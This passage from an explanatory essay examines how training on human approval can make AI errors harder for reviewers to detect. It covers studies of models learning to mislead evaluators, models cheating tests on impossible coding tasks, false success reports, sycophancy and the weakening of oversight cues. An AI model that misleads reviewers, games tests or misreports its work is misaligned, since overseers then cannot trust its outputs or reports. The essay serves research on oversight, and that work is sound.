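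With the task-specific reward, d' became negative, meaning that evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones. Evaluators tried at least as hard after the model's training as before. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of evaluators making more mistakes after the training.

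A longer time limit might have helped, but raters who take longer produce less training data. One of the research problems AISI lists is whether extra time for reflection helps or hurts training overall.

### How a cue loses its validity

Before Wen's models were trained on human approval, surface cues such as fluency, confidence and apparent thoroughness were somewhat useful for judging whether their outputs were correct. Arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator ran. After training, these signs of error became less common, even though the models made no fewer errors.

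Suppose a reviewer uses two cues, how polished an output is and how well a spot check of its content goes. Each cue has a d' of 1, their errors are independent, and the reviewer weights them equally, which is ideal. The table shows what happens if training changes how polished the outputs are while the reviewer keeps the same weights and cut-off.

| | d' | c | Flawed outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected |
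|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0 | 24% | 24% |
| Flawed outputs become as polished as sound ones | 0.71 | 0.35 | 50% | 24% |
| All outputs then become more polished, by one standard deviation | 0.71 | 1.06 | 76% | 8% |

The first change reduces sensitivity, because polish no longer separates flawed outputs from sound ones. The second does not affect sensitivity but makes the reviewer more likely to accept outputs. The criterion rises only because the midpoint between flawed and sound outputs has moved. The reviewer has not become more lenient in either case.

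A reviewer could recover some of the lost sensitivity by realising that polish no longer indicates quality and relying on the spot check alone, which would give a d' of 1. But polish is as easy to notice as before, and a reviewer who never learns which outputs were wrong has no reason to stop trusting it.

The estimates for Wen's experiment fit this account fairly well. With the general reward, evaluators accepted more wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones, losing sensitivity and also shifting towards acceptance. With the task-specific reward, they accepted more wrong answers and rejected more right ones, and nearly all of the change was a loss of sensitivity.

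*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) shows that confident wording and length can sway people even when neither indicates whether an answer is right. Participants estimated the probability that a language model's answer was correct. In one experiment, the researchers had models say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of their actual confidence, and varied the length of the explanation. Participants trusted confidently worded answers much more, and trusted long explanations more than short ones.

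Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings imply a d' of about 0.14 with long explanations and 0.25 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", a difference that could be due to chance. People did better when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. The problem was therefore that the wording carried no information, not that people paid attention to it.

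People may not notice that their judgment has become worse. After the model was trained, Wen's evaluators more often said they were certain that a wrong answer was right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with AI help had an average confidence above 0.6 even when they were wrong. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

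### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard procedure that was not designed to mislead anyone. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and dispute this. The software cut off the passages so early that 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, based on GPT-4o's ratings. The reward model did not receive the passages, so it could reward arguments that sounded good but could not check them. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

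They then gave both models the full passages and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They tested only the general reward and did not repeat the human evaluation. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

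In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software. They withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Some rating work is like this, but the original paper did not mention it, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid it.

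The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such outputs, but not the finding that evaluators had more trouble detecting errors in the trained models' outputs. It also shows why a fall in d' need not mean more harm. Suppose that training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and that the share of wrong answers evaluators approved still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Evaluators would then approve 20 wrong answers per 100 answers instead of 24, because there would be fewer wrong answers to approve.

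Nobody seems to have repeated the human part of the experiment with a newer model, and models have improved greatly since Llama 2. There is other evidence that training a model for approval can make it less accurate. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how overly agreeable chatbots affect novices, recounts OpenAI's explanation of why one of its models became too agreeable. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept this tendency in check. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' ratings has caused such problems in practice, but they think it differs in important ways from training on hired raters' verdicts.

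### The errors that remain after review

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply similar reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents gathers evidence on whether the next is safe to use. This evidence is used to estimate the probability that the next model is not pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to deceive anyone.

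The argument starts with tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about behaviour in real use. Training on people's verdicts removes the mistakes they notice, so those that remain are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. In many fields, later experiments would expose these mistakes, but here the first sign of them could be the release of a dangerous model.

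Training on human approval can make a model's remaining errors harder to catch while reducing the number that reviewers miss. Suppose an untrained model makes 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 76 of the 100. If training eliminates exactly the errors that reviewers catch, 8 obvious and 16 subtle ones remain. Reviewers now catch only 43% of the errors, but the number they miss falls from 24 to about 14.

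That conclusion changes if some of the errors that disappear come back in a subtler form. In this example, reviewers would miss more errors than before if more than 13 of the 76 came back this way. Selection almost automatically makes hard-to-catch errors a larger share of those that remain, but whether training makes matters worse overall depends on how often it disguises errors instead of removing them.

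Bowkis and colleagues also argue that errors will be more strongly correlated in AI-generated research than in human research, because AI agents share training data, training methods and often the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rest on the same theory of how such models work. If each result is three times as likely when the model is safe, ten independent results would favour safety by 59,000 to 1. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and the tests would then come out well whether or not the model is safe, the ratio is only about 10 to 1. Correlation neglect would therefore lead a reader to greatly overestimate the evidence for safety.

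Bowkis and colleagues argue for much of this without measuring it. They do cite figures on current models' misconduct. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But these are errors that someone detected, and the researchers say that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The figures do not show how many errors survive review, whether those errors become subtler with training, or whether AI agents' research errors are more correlated than people's.

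### Agreement about research proposals

If reviewers cannot check research against known results, the best available standard may be other experts' opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how consistent such opinions are and whether AI models can predict them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

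The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and felt strongly confident after the discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's choice in 60%. Assuming the researchers' choices are correct, these rates correspond to a d' of about 1.0 for people and 0.4 for the model.

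The figure for people usually compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second, which adds noise. Agreement was 83% when one other researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. The figure for the model may overstate its ability. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would also be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real ability.

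Fable 5 also seems to have relied too much on how well each proposal answered the question Opus 4.6 had been given, although the instructions said not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs from the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

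The 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Before discussion, and without any selection for confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals for the same question, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A model trained on such first impressions would learn mostly noise, plus whatever surface features the raters happened to like.

Some of the disagreement was avoidable. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of it to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about relevant earlier work. A reader commenting on the online version of *TASTE* pointed out that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. More time would probably do less to reduce the 23% that came from different expectations of what would work, or the 21% that came from different views of what matters.

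### Better tools, verified rewards and fresh cues

One response is to make outputs easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write correct solutions that a smaller model could verify. As training progressed, people with limited time also became more accurate at checking its solutions. They became less accurate at checking solutions from a model trained to fool the smaller one, so the benefit depends on what the training rewards.

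AI checkers can also look for errors that people overlook. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs of the same research papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were all omissions, which were also the hardest errors for AI judges of medical notes to detect. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would accumulate as more systems are added.

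A checking tool also needs to be tested on the kind of error it will be used to catch. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the programs in Wen and colleagues' own experiment.

Rewarding verified results removes the incentive to produce answers that merely look right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only true correctness, correctness improved and the approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the other rewards. But the answers were no easier to judge. Their accompanying arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". The method also requires a way to verify results, which is missing in the research that Bowkis and colleagues discuss. Developers could train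 models on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, but Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can confirm this without being able to judge the harder task.

Reviewers can also use cues that played no part in training. One such cue is the model's internal confidence. In Steyvers's experiments, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a d' of about 1.0, compared with about 0.3 for people who read the ordinary explanations. Another is the model's answer to a question about its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether someone was wrong not to tip for a takeaway meal, and adds that they think so. The model agrees. An overseer then asks whether the model would have said the same if the user had not given an opinion. The correct answer is that it would not have, because the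 model answered the user's question with "no" in 14 of 15 attempts when the opinion was left out. The original reply contains no sign of this, so a reviewer could not have found it by reading more carefully.

New cues can become less informative as models are trained further. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that models' tendency to disclose their failures is unstable under reinforcement learning, so an admission that was informative in one version of a model may not be in the next. Developers will also be tempted to reward a model for doing well on any cue that works, which could make the cue less informative, as happened with fluency. They could check whether a cue still works by measuring its d' on outputs with known errors after each round of training, as long as they keep those outputs out of the training data.
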